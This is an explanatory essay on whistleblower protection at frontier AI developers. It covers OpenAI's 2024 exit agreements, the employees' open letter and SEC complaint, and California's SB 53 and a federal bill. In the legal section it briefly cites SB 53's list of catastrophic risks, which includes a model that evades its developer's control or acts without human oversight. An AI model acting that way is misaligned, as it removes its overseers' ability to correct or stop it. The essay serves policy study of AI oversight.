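# Whistleblower protection as a way to manage AI risk and to check what AI developers say

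## What whistleblowing is, and how it became an issue at AI companies

A whistleblower is a person with inside access to an organisation who discloses its wrongdoing, danger or falsehood to someone who could act on it. Most are employees, though contractors and former staff count too. Employers sometimes retaliate, which means harming a person for making a report, for example through dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or shares, or legal threats. Whistleblower laws forbid retaliation only for some reports, called protected disclosures. Whether a report qualifies depends on its content, what the reporter believed and who received it. The core example in the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* is an employee who notices that his employer is breaking the law and tells the authorities. If the employer fires him for it, he can typically sue or complain to a government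 agency, and may win money or his job back.

A whistleblower can report through three kinds of channel: inside the company (to a manager, a hotline or the board), to a public authority, or to the press and the public. People inside the company can fix a problem fastest, but they may have caused it. An authority may have the power to demand documents but no staff who can understand them. Information given to the press can reach anyone, including people who would misuse technical details.

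### Leaks, dissent, incident reports and audits

Leaking is one of several activities that look like whistleblowing. A leak is any unauthorised release of confidential material, whether or not it reveals wrongdoing. An employee who passes product plans to a gossip site is only leaking, but one who gives a journalist proof that the company lied is also whistleblowing.

Public dissent is criticism from an insider that rests on opinion or on facts already known. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on the long-term risks of AI, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as NBC Los Angeles reported. His remark comes close to whistleblowing, because only an insider could judge such a thing, but it did not identify a document that a regulator could request or an event it could investigate.

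In incident reporting, the company tells an authority or the public that something went wrong, so the company writes the account. In an audit, outsiders examine the company, usually with its agreement. Auditors can only ask about what they have thought of, but a whistleblower may bring up something that nobody outside the company knew to ask about.

Suppose that an AI company says publicly that its new model gives no useful help with making a pathogen, and an employee sends a regulator unpublished test results in which the model gives such help. She meets the definition of a whistleblower, whether or not any law protects her, because she has inside access, the results contradict the company's statement, and the regulator can act on them. If the results had only confirmed what the company had already published, she would have leaked documents without disclosing any wrongdoing.

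A researcher who resigns and warns in a newspaper that the industry is moving too fast, without revealing anything new, is engaging in public dissent. The warning may be brave and correct, and readers can reasonably take note that an insider chose to leave, but it gives nobody a fact to check.

An engineer who posts a model's weights online is not a whistleblower on any sensible reading. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone with enough hardware can run the model from them. They show no wrongdoing by themselves, and most people who download them can do nothing about the company's conduct. The Institute for Law & AI warns against a law loose enough to protect every disclosure about advanced models, since a company could then get a competitor's weights by hiring away one employee. The engineer might be a whistleblower if he gave the weights in confidence to a government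 laboratory to show that the model's safeguards fail, because the disclosure would point to a specific danger and the laboratory could act on it.

### What AI developers publish about risk

The companies at issue are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They publish two main kinds of document about risk. A safety framework is a standing policy that sets out which severe risks the company tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a given level of risk. OpenAI calls its framework the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic calls its the Responsible Scaling Policy. A model report, often called a "system card", comes out with a particular model and describes the tests, their results and the safeguards. The company's own staff write both. Outside testers sometimes contribute, but the company generally decides which version of the model they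 see and for how long. Readers may therefore worry that what the company declared is false, or that it left out something that matters. In 2024 nearly all of this publication was voluntary. Employees who wrote to the companies that June complained that developers had only weak obligations to share what they knew with governments, and none to share it with civil society.

### OpenAI's exit papers

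Two kinds of contract can keep an insider quiet. A non-disclosure agreement forbids revealing confidential information, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even if it is based on public facts. The invented researcher who resigned and criticized the company without revealing anything confidential would breach a non-disparagement agreement but not a non-disclosure agreement.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, asked departing employees to accept both. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, broke the story on 17 May 2024. In the passage that Willison (2024) quotes, she described an agreement that forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which is the share of the company an employee has already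 earned under their contract's schedule. At a start-up, this equity is often most of a person's pay, and employees regard it much like salary they have already received.

Piper's second story for Vox, on 22 May, reproduced key documents. The separation letter gave employees 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their equity. In two cases, though, the termination papers expired after seven days. When one person asked for two more weeks to review them, an OpenAI representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". Most people signed. After one person refused and found a lawyer, the company told him he would keep his equity but threatened to exclude him from future tender offers.

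The second threat mattered because OpenAI was a private company, so its employees could not sell their equity on a stock exchange. They had to wait for a tender offer, a round of sales that the company organises. A former employee whom the company excludes from every round has equity worth millions on paper but no way to sell it. As Vox pointed out, OpenAI could do this and still say truthfully that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

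Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, refused to sign when he resigned in 2024. He later wrote that the equity at stake was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth; a later estimate put it at about $2 million. He said he wanted to remain able to criticise the company and was not yet sure what he would say. The confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined still applied, but he kept the right to express an opinion.

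In the end he did not have to pay. On 18 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly apologised, writing that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. The documents in Vox are hard to reconcile with these statements. Kwon's signature was on the separation letter with the 60-day deadline. Altman's was on the April 2023 incorporation documents for the holding company that handled the equity, which gave OpenAI several ways to cancel equity or block its sale. A signature does not prove that the signer read every clause, and OpenAI did not answer Vox's question about the apparent contradiction. But without documents from insiders, nobody outside the company could have checked the claims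 in the apology.

On 23 May OpenAI promised its former employees, in a memo quoted by CNBC and carried by NBC Los Angeles, that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed the agreement. OpenAI also said that it would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release people from existing ones, except where the obligation was mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that this released a majority of past employees. However, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024) noted that the agreement also barred people from disclosing its existence, so outsiders could not be confident that a particular person was free to speak unless that person clearly said so. The post invited former employees to say so and offered to keep a public list.

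The retreat also left the law unchanged. The Institute for Law & AI notes that American law usually lets adults sign away whatever rights they choose. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a non-disclosure agreement against a legitimate whistleblower, but a person deciding whether to speak out can't count on that.

### The open letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They argued that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight, and that without effective government oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. Eleven signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven signed by name and six anonymously. All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously,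 and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. Kokotajlo told the New York Times (republished in the NZ Herald) that the OpenAI employees withheld their names for fear of retaliation. Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company was proud of its track record.

The letter asks companies to commit to four things:

1. They will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risk, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
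2. They will set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. They will support a culture of open criticism, in which employees may raise concerns about risk with those same bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. They will not retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risk after other processes have failed.

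OpenAI had already conceded much of the point about non-disparagement twelve days earlier. The demand about confidential information goes much further, because a company would have to tolerate breaches of its own contracts. The signatories limit this demand by saying that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and should use an adequate anonymous process first once one exists. Until then, they want employees to remain free to go to the public. They don't specify who decides whether a process is adequate or when it has failed, and a company and a frightened employee are unlikely to agree on either. All four commitments are also promises by the companies, which are hard to rely on if the companies' incentives are as bad as the signatories say.

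By the definition above, the letter is mostly public dissent, though much of the press called its signatories whistleblowers. The letter describes incentives and contracts in general terms and discloses no particular test result, decision or false statement. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* asked what had been left out. Confidentiality agreements may have kept signatories from saying more, and the signatories complain in the letter that such agreements block employees from voicing concerns to anyone except the company. Some signatories may instead have been worried about where the industry was heading and had no single hidden fact to reveal. An outsider could not tell which explanation was right from the letter alone.

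### The complaint to the SEC

In a letter dated 1 July 2024, lawyers for "one or more" anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American securities markets, to investigate the company's contracts. The letter, reported in *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (Luskin, 2024), followed a formal complaint to the agency. The case is based on an SEC rule that prohibits companies from impeding people who want to report possible securities violations to it, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) explains.

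The lawyers alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, and that its agreements made employees give up the awards the agency pays for useful information. They also alleged that employees needed OpenAI's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities, and they objected to secrecy about the agreements themselves.

The lawyers wanted enforcement even though OpenAI was already changing its documents. They cited a 2015 case in which the SEC penalised KBR, an engineering contractor, even though KBR had agreed to fix its wording and contact the affected employees. They reasoned that other AI companies would be influenced by a penalty but not by a quiet correction at one company.

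These were one side's allegations, and neither OpenAI nor the SEC immediately responded to the press, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Senator Chuck Grassley, whose office had received the whistleblowers' letter, asked Altman whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, how many employees had requested to disclose information to federal authorities since 2023, and whether the company had let them (Grassley, 2024).

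### Dangerous but legal

The SEC complaint is much closer to typical whistleblowing than the open letter, because insiders gave unpublished contracts to an agency with the power to punish. But the complaint's legal case was that OpenAI's employment contracts broke a federal rule. Insiders who feared what the models might do often had no rule to cite about that danger.

The open letter's signatories wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", whereas no regulation yet covered many of the risks that worried them. The Institute for Law & AI gives an example. A company's internal tests show that a model, with a little manipulation, gives extremely effective help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway, and an employee who worked on the tests wants to tell the government. In the summer of 2024, the most important whistleblower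 statute for AI companies was California's general one, which protected reports that someone had broken a law or regulation. If releasing the model broke none, the statute did not protect her. Federal trade-secret law had a similar gap. It gave immunity for telling officials a secret in confidence, but only for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law. California has since passed a statute aimed at part of this gap.

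## The argument that protecting whistleblowers reduces AI risk

Suppose a frontier developer is three weeks from releasing a model when a safety test shows it gives serious help with making a biological weapon. A competitor has just launched a strong product. The managers add a filter that the testers think users can easily get around, and keep the release date. One of the testers wants to tell someone who has the power to intervene.

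People who want the law to protect her usually hope that her report would make the release less dangerous. That hope depends on five premises:

1. Insiders learn of serious risks before outsiders do.
2. Commercial pressure sometimes keeps companies from disclosing those risks or fixing them.
3. Some insiders would report the risks, but fear of retaliation stops them.
4. Legal protection removes enough of that fear to change what some of them do.
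5. Someone who receives the report can act on it in time.

A new law would stop this particular release only if all five conditions held. If each held in 80% of such cases, independently of the others, all five would hold in about a third of them.

### Who makes the argument

Researchers were calling for whistleblower protection before the open letter of June 2024. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which the journal Science published about two weeks before the letter, said that "[r]egulators should mandate whistleblower protections". The recommendation appears under the heading "Government insight", next to incident reporting, registration of frontier systems and monitoring of supercomputers. The paper presents protection mainly as a way to get information to governments.

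Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, proposes that an American agency approve frontier models before release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft designs. He wants whistleblowers to be rewarded as well as protected. He worries most about secret internal use, in which a company finishes a training run under the agency's supervision and then gives its own engineers an unapproved copy of the model. The engineers would know about this use, which an inspector could easily miss.

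In September 2024, the month he vetoed the contested AI safety bill SB 1047, California Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls whistleblower protections, outside evaluations and public information sharing "key instruments to increase transparency", and describes its general approach as "trust but verify". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists whistleblower protection among risk governance practices because much AI development happens "behind closed doors", but does not recommend it.

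The argument in these works rests on incentives and on experience in other industries. None of them measures how employees of AI companies behave with and without protection, so each premise needs to be checked separately.

### 1. Insiders learn of serious risks before outsiders do

Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, argue that the people who built a model will often be the only ones with the information and expertise to identify its risks. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) makes the same assumption about a government-run project to build AI of roughly human-level generality. The project's leaders would also depend on technical teams to tell them about new dangers, so the problem would remain if the state replaced the companies.

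AI developers tell outsiders little about the risks of their models. Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on what they make public. The developers averaged 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about what they do to reduce them.

But insiders aren't always the first to learn of a risk. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers often discover a model's capabilities only after release. Bommasani and colleagues note that citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to spot harm from a technology, and that thousands of outsiders are willing to test models, far more than any company employs. Some of the experts surveyed for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) expected whistleblower protections to be less effective against risks to democratic processes,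 because such harms can be diffuse and hard to identify. The premise is therefore strong for a specific result in an internal test, like the one in the invented case, but weak for harm that builds up slowly among users.

The argument also assumes that companies will keep letting safety staff see the evidence. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI challenged this assumption in his criticism of the open letter, which Zvi Mowshowitz collected in *OpenAI #8*. Achiam agreed that some form of whistleblower protection is necessary, but he objected to the demand that companies tolerate disclosures of confidential information, which he thought would let safety staff disclose whatever they personally judged necessary. He argued that such disclosures could be dangerous in themselves and would break an unwritten agreement. Under that agreement, employees could talk publicly about catastrophic risk, with support from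 the heads of the laboratories, as long as they kept confidential information to themselves. He told the signatories "Good luck getting product staff to add you to meetings" if colleagues expected them to sabotage the launch.

If Achiam is right, a law meant to expose dangerous test results could reduce the number of people who know about them. Managers who expect a tester to report results outside the company might order fewer tests, share the results with fewer people, or avoid writing them down.

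Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had invited her into launch discussions to hear her ethical concerns, even though they knew she might delay the product. She said they did not want to launch with a serious problem and trusted her to be reasonable. This is one person's experience at one company, and it concerns objections raised within those discussions, while Achiam was worried about what happens when objections are taken outside them.

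Jacob Hilton, one of the signatories, argued that the public can't tell whether a company is keeping its voluntary safety commitments, and that an employee who finds it has broken one may have nobody to turn to except the company. He saw this as a reason to accept some loss of candour. thezvi thought the demand about confidential information went too far, though not as far as Achiam claimed, and would have preferred a regulator that could receive such information in confidence.

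Achiam's objection is strongest against a right to go to the press and weaker against the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025. According to Bullock and Arnold, the bill would protect reports about dangers only if they go to appropriate officials or stay inside the company. A confidential report to an official does not reveal a recipe to the public or a trade secret to a competitor. But managers who fear a regulator also have a reason to keep meetings small. Neither side offered data on how laboratories behave once their staff can report outside.

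### 2. Commercial pressure sometimes keeps companies from disclosing or fixing risks

According to Bengio and colleagues, developers who don't know how to make their systems reliably safe must either risk building unsafe ones or fall behind competitors who accept more risk. The financial incentives criticized in the open letter also discourage disclosure.

The pressure can weaken safety testing without producing a cover-up. Hilton praised OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as thorough, but he worried that the teams carrying it out would get too little time and could do little about it. For example, managers could keep a promise to test every model but give the testers four days for work that needs four weeks.

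Outright deception also happens, at least in other industries. Salvador writes that Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. When regulators asked about the discrepancy, the company gave them false explanations that sounded technical. In August 2015 an employee defied his supervisors and told the regulators about the devices, and Volkswagen admitted the truth soon after. The case shows that a large company under regular inspection can mislead its inspectors about a test, though one case is weak evidence of how often companies do so.

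AI companies have also disclosed bad news about their own products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out a model having crossed a danger threshold. These developers added safeguards as a precaution. The announcements don't refute the premise that pressure sometimes prevents disclosure, but they do mean that in many cases a whistleblower would have had nothing to add.

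### 3. Fear of retaliation stops some insiders from reporting

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Employers or others retaliated in 57–67% of them (a range because the facts of some cases are unclear), and four of the 30 whistleblowers received death threats. Fear of retaliation was a reason not to report in over 40% of cases.

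All 30 people in the sample reported anyway, so it can't show how many others fear silenced. Beri and Baker acknowledge this and gathered what they could about colleagues who had kept quiet, but the data were too sparse to publish. Their sources also list famous cases, which may involve more retaliation than usual because a ruined career attracts more coverage.

Working at an AI company can add other pressures to stay silent. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) discusses why employees might censor themselves even in front of reviewers the company has invited in. They may worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement. If everyone at the company gains from a launch or from a rise in the company's value, an employee who delays the launch also costs her colleagues money. In the invented case, the tester's friends on the product team may own shares whose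 value depends on the release she wants to stop.

Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and later founded the AI-testing organisation METR, gave a more complicated account, which thezvi reproduced. She had signed OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, but as far as she could recall, the possible financial penalty never affected her decisions. She thought other forces did more to restrain criticism, including confidentiality agreements and the desire to be a neutral researcher rather than a campaigner. Laboratories could also discourage critics informally, for example by losing interest in joint research with them or making life harder for their colleagues.

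Her account supports the premise that insiders hold back, but it also suggests that a law against retaliation would prevent less of their silence, because a court that orders a company to reinstate an employee can't make researchers want to work with her.

### 4. Legal protection removes enough of that fear to change behaviour

Some people think existing employment law is enough, and American law does offer more than California's general statute. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that over fifty federal statutes contain whistleblower protections, though it calls such protection only a partial answer to trade secrecy. Judges in many states also bar employers from firing someone for a reason that violates a clearly established public policy. The Institute for Law & AI notes that reports that serve public safety often qualify for this protection, so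 the tester might well win in court.

A potential whistleblower has to decide whether to come forward before any court rules on whether the law protects her. The federal statutes mostly cover particular industries or subjects, such as railways and food, and even a lawyer often can't predict how a judge will apply the general doctrine to new facts. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a clear new statute could therefore encourage even people the old law already covered to come forward, because they would read about it in the news.

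The experience of Jeremy Schlatter, another former OpenAI employee quoted by thezvi, makes this plausible. When OpenAI released him from his non-disparagement agreement, he wanted to say so publicly, but he was still banned from mentioning the agreement, so he first wrote to the company and got permission. He described himself as perhaps unusually cautious, but someone who hesitates to announce his own release would hesitate much longer to disclose a dangerous test result.

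The claim that existing law is enough will become stronger if governments regulate AI more heavily. Salvador observes that once a law specifies which conduct is illegal, ordinary whistleblower protections would cover reports of it, although he thinks new kinds of risk may still require more protection.

Another objection is that protection comes only after the damage is done. The tester's lawsuit might take a year or two, during which she would have no salary and would face excellent lawyers. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, several experts doubted that such laws work in practice and pointed to past retaliation in other fields.

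This objection is largely correct about lawsuits. The prospect of losing one should discourage some employers from retaliating, but an angry manager may not weigh that risk. Other measures take effect earlier. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would make any contract that waives its rights unenforceable, so a company would have much less to threaten an employee with while she is deciding whether to report. Anonymity can prevent retaliation altogether, and Beri and Baker recommend that an AI whistleblower office accept anonymous reports through a lawyer or an online platform. Anonymity would protect the tester less, though, if only six people saw the result.

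Beri and Baker also recommend paying whistleblowers a share of the resulting penalty, perhaps 10–30% as in American financial regulation. Salvador wants rewards too. A large payment could make up for lost equity and a damaged career, which reinstatement often can't. But if releasing the model is legal, the company pays no penalty and the tester gets nothing, so these rewards depend on enforceable rules.

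Companies could also promise not to retaliate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers' published promises. Microsoft received 75% for reporting channels that offer anonymity and protection from retaliation. xAI received the same score for promising to protect people who report that it has not followed its framework, including those who warn government agencies of imminent threats to public safety. OpenAI received 25% because it had a whistleblower policy but did not promise not to retaliate. A promise is a poor substitute for an enforceable right, because the tester would be relying on the same managers she was reporting.

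A clear statute would probably lead some more people to report, especially cautious people who already want to. It would have less effect on those who mainly fear losing friends or their standing as researchers.

### 5. Someone who receives the report can act in time

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, set out what a government body needs before developers report safety information to it. They were writing about reports that companies make themselves, but a whistleblower's report places the same demands on whoever receives it. The body needs:

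- information security, because the test result may itself help someone make a weapon;
- technical competence, so that it can tell a serious result from a badly designed test;
- governance capacity, meaning the staff and the legal authority to respond;
- independence, so that it carries out its response impartially.

They describe this combination as a new muscle that governments will have to develop.

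Legal authority may be the hardest to find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that there is no established way to check, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. Where no agency can delay a launch, an official who believes the tester can call the company, warn other departments or prepare for an attack, but the managers may still release the model on schedule. Salvador's proposal avoids this problem because an agency would have to certify each model before release, and it could stop a release by withholding the certificate.

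Timing adds to the problem. In the cases that Beri and Baker collected, 80% of the wrongdoing was ongoing, and where they knew the end date, it had typically lasted about three years. At least two thirds of the whistleblowers first reported the problem within a year of discovering it. That is fast enough to interrupt a long fraud, but the tester has only three weeks. After a late report, the company can still withdraw a model that it keeps on its own servers, but it can't recover weights that it has published.

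Someone also has to read the report. Beri and Baker want a central office with enough staff and money to review tips, partly because people stop sending tips to an office that ignores them. The Institute for Law & AI recommends a hotline or a designated office. In 2025 it suggested that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security might be the natural choice if the bureau continued to collect reports from frontier developers.

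This premise is the most likely of the five to fail. Legislators can forbid retaliation with a short law, but they would have to do more to hire biologists who understand AI and give them the power to stop a launch.

### Four ways that protection could reduce risk

Protecting whistleblowers could reduce risk in ways other than stopping a launch. It could work through four mechanisms, some of which require less from the government than others.

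The most obvious way that protecting whistleblowers can reduce risk is by helping to detect a hidden danger. The tester sends an agency the questions and the model's answers. The agency's biologists repeat the test, confirm the result and press the company to wait for a better filter. If the company refuses, other parts of the government can still tighten controls on the materials an attacker would need. Detection requires nearly everything to go right, from the tester's access to the agency's competence.

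Protection could also deter managers from concealing the danger, even if nobody makes a report. Suppose the company would gain $200 million by hiding the test result and launching on time, but would lose $1 billion if exposed. Concealment then pays only if the chance of exposure is below 20%. If a new law raises the managers' estimate of that chance from 10% to 30%, purely selfish managers will disclose the result or fix the model. These figures are invented, but they show that deterrence depends on how likely managers think a report is and how much it would hurt them. If the only consequence is a letter from an agency, raising the chance of exposure achieves little. Deterrence can also backfire, as Achiam feared, because managers can lower the chance of exposure by telling fewer people.

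Third, the company may fix the problem internally. Half of the people Beri and Baker studied made their first report inside the organisation, while over 80% made their last one outside it, so the organisation often had a chance to respond before the matter went further. When the tester takes her result to the head of safety, both know that she could go to the government next, so the company has more reason to accept a two-week delay to replace the filter. The law has to protect her internal report as well, or she would be safer going straight to the government. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* adds that a channel for dissent should resolve concerns and not merely record them. This mechanism requires little technical skill from the government, but the threat of an outside report has to be credible.

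Finally, a whistleblower's report can inform legislators. Kolt and colleagues note that early drafts of the EU's AI Act failed to address foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that policymakers still have limited information about how developers test for new risks. Suppose the agency receives the tester's report too late and the company releases the model. Legislators could still learn that managers overrode an alarming test and that no rule required them to tell anyone. They could then require developers to report such results before the next release. This process is slow and does nothing about the model already in use. Whistleblowers' reports are also a skewed sample, because they contain what troubled somebody enough to take a risk. They can show that a failure is possible but are poor evidence of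 how often it happens, which is a reason to combine them with the regular reporting that Kolt and colleagues propose.

### Why opponents of heavier regulation support it

Whistleblower protection has drawn support from people who usually disagree about AI policy. Bullock and Arnold report favourable reactions to SB 53, a Californian bill with whistleblower provisions, from Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the commentator Dean Ball, who both usually put innovation first. Representative Jay Obernolte, who led an effort in Congress to stop states from regulating AI, helped introduce the House version of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The Institute for Law & AI adds that growing conservative distrust of large technology companies and the scandal over OpenAI's contracts won sympathy for an idea that had once looked like a left-wing labour measure.

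Protecting whistleblowers is attractive mainly because it places little burden on companies. Bullock and Arnold stress that the federal bill would not require a company to run a test, obtain a licence or delay a product. The company would only have to avoid punishing people who lawfully report. Broader versions are more burdensome. For example, Bommasani and colleagues note that covering contractors and other third parties may require developers to build additional reporting channels.

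Legislators can also support whistleblower protection without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. Those who think the risks are mostly imaginary can expect few serious reports and little disruption, while those who think the risks are grave can expect the reports to prove it. Rules that prescribe particular tests or forbid particular releases would force legislators to settle that disagreement first.

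A law that only forbids the tester's managers to punish her does not stop them from releasing the model if they are willing to do so whatever the government thinks.

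## Which reports the law protects, and who may receive them

Whether the tester's managers can legally punish her depends on where she works and what she reports. Legislators have to decide what people may report, how sure they must be, whom the law covers, who may receive the report, whether a contract can cancel the right, and what a court can do about retaliation.

California matters most because most frontier developers have their headquarters there. Its general whistleblower statute, *California Labor Code § 1102.5*, covers employees in every industry. *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026 and covers only frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The governor of Illinois signed a similar law on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law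 firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The European Union's AI Act extends a 2019 directive on whistleblowers to reports that a company has infringed the Act.

The U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) is a bill that would add federal protection. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Twenty-two groups later wrote to the chairman of the responsible Senate committee in support, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) lists it as still pending after that attempt.

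### Violation of law or serious danger

Section 1102.5 protects only reports of lawbreaking. This works well for fraud or unpaid wages, where everyone knows the conduct is illegal, but the law often lags behind new technology. Bullock and Arnold give the example of Napster, a file-sharing service founded in 1999, which nobody knew at first was legal or not. By the time the courts had decided, new sites had taken its place, and courts found some of those lawful until the Supreme Court ruled otherwise in 2005. An employee who wanted to report one of those sites before that ruling would have had to guess how the Supreme Court would rule.

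SB 53 fills part of this gap. It protects reports of a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model does one of the following:

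- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The tester's result easily fits this definition, but many other serious results would not. In Bullock and Arnold's main example, a safety test shows that a model can plan and execute cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. That damage is far below the threshold, so the result would qualify only if the attacks could also seriously injure more than 50 people. The single-incident rule also excludes harm that builds up one user at a time, such as the chatbot-linked mental health crises that Legal 500 mentions as a reason for federal protection.

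The Institute for Law & AI criticised an early draft of SB 53 because it would not cover, for example, a model that gives excellent guidance on building conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. The final law lowered the draft's casualty threshold from 100 people to 50, but its list of dangers still omits conventional explosives, so it does not cover this example either. The final whistleblower rules apply to dangers from any general-purpose model that a frontier developer makes, whereas the law's publishing duties apply only to models above the computing threshold.

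The federal bill covers violations of federal law related to AI, security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, and "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum number of casualties for a danger to qualify.

Even supporters of the bill have criticised the words about an appropriate response. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis from two organisations that work on whistleblowing and AI risk, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue that this wording has no precedent in federal whistleblower law. A whistleblower would have to establish both that a danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic, as the tester's managers could with their weak filter.

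This criticism is somewhat overstated, because the bill also protects reports of conduct that the employee "reasonably believes" meets the definition. The tester would not have to prove that the filter was inadequate, only that a sensible tester could think so. The wording also makes some sense, because a company that finds a danger and fixes it has done nothing wrong. But nobody can predict how courts would read "appropriately", and a person deciding whether to risk her job needs to know. Gitau and colleagues would delete the requirement, which would protect a few more reports about dangers the company had already fixed. Those reports would do little harm if they went to officials in confidence.

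The broader standard they prefer is already in use. The Institute for Law & AI notes that Illinois protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". New York's general whistleblower law also covers dangers to public health and safety, according to *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026). These laws make it hard to argue that such a standard is unworkable, but they do little for the many AI researchers who work in California.

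The European rules, like section 1102.5, protect only reports about breaches of law. But the AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. Releasing such a model with a filter known to be weak may breach this duty, so the tester could report it as a violation.

### How a ban on false statements makes a lie reportable

A company that lies to the public about its safety tests does not necessarily break the law. In Bullock and Arnold's cyberattack example, the company also publicly misrepresents its test results, yet they call the illegality of its behaviour "highly uncertain". An employee who wanted to report the lie under section 1102.5 would first have to find a law that the lie broke.

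SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, also may not make such statements about whether they are following their own safety frameworks.

Suppose the company writes in its model report that the new model gives no useful help with biological weapons, while the tester's file shows that it does. The ban then works as follows:

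1. The statement concerns a catastrophic risk and is false on a point that matters, so the company has violated SB 53 by making it.
2. The tester has reasonable cause to believe this, because she has the file.
3. She sends the file to California's Attorney General, and SB 53 forbids the company to retaliate.
4. The Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation.

She no longer has to argue that the danger is specific and substantial. The main question is whether a published sentence matches a document, which is easier to settle than how many people a model might help to kill.

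The ban on false statements helps her colleagues outside safety work even more. SB 53 protects reports of danger only when they come from staff who work on safety, but other employees can still report violations of SB 53 under section 1102.5. A press officer could therefore report that the company's announcement about a danger is false, but if the company had said nothing, he could not safely report the danger itself.

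Large developers must also comply with their own frameworks. If a company's framework says that it will not release a model at this level of risk, releasing one is a violation, whatever the company says about it. Promises that were voluntary in 2024 are now binding, and employees can report a company for breaking them. But this gives companies a reason to promise less. The law specifies which subjects a framework must describe but lets companies set the standards, and it is difficult to show that a company has broken a promise to apply "appropriate safeguards".

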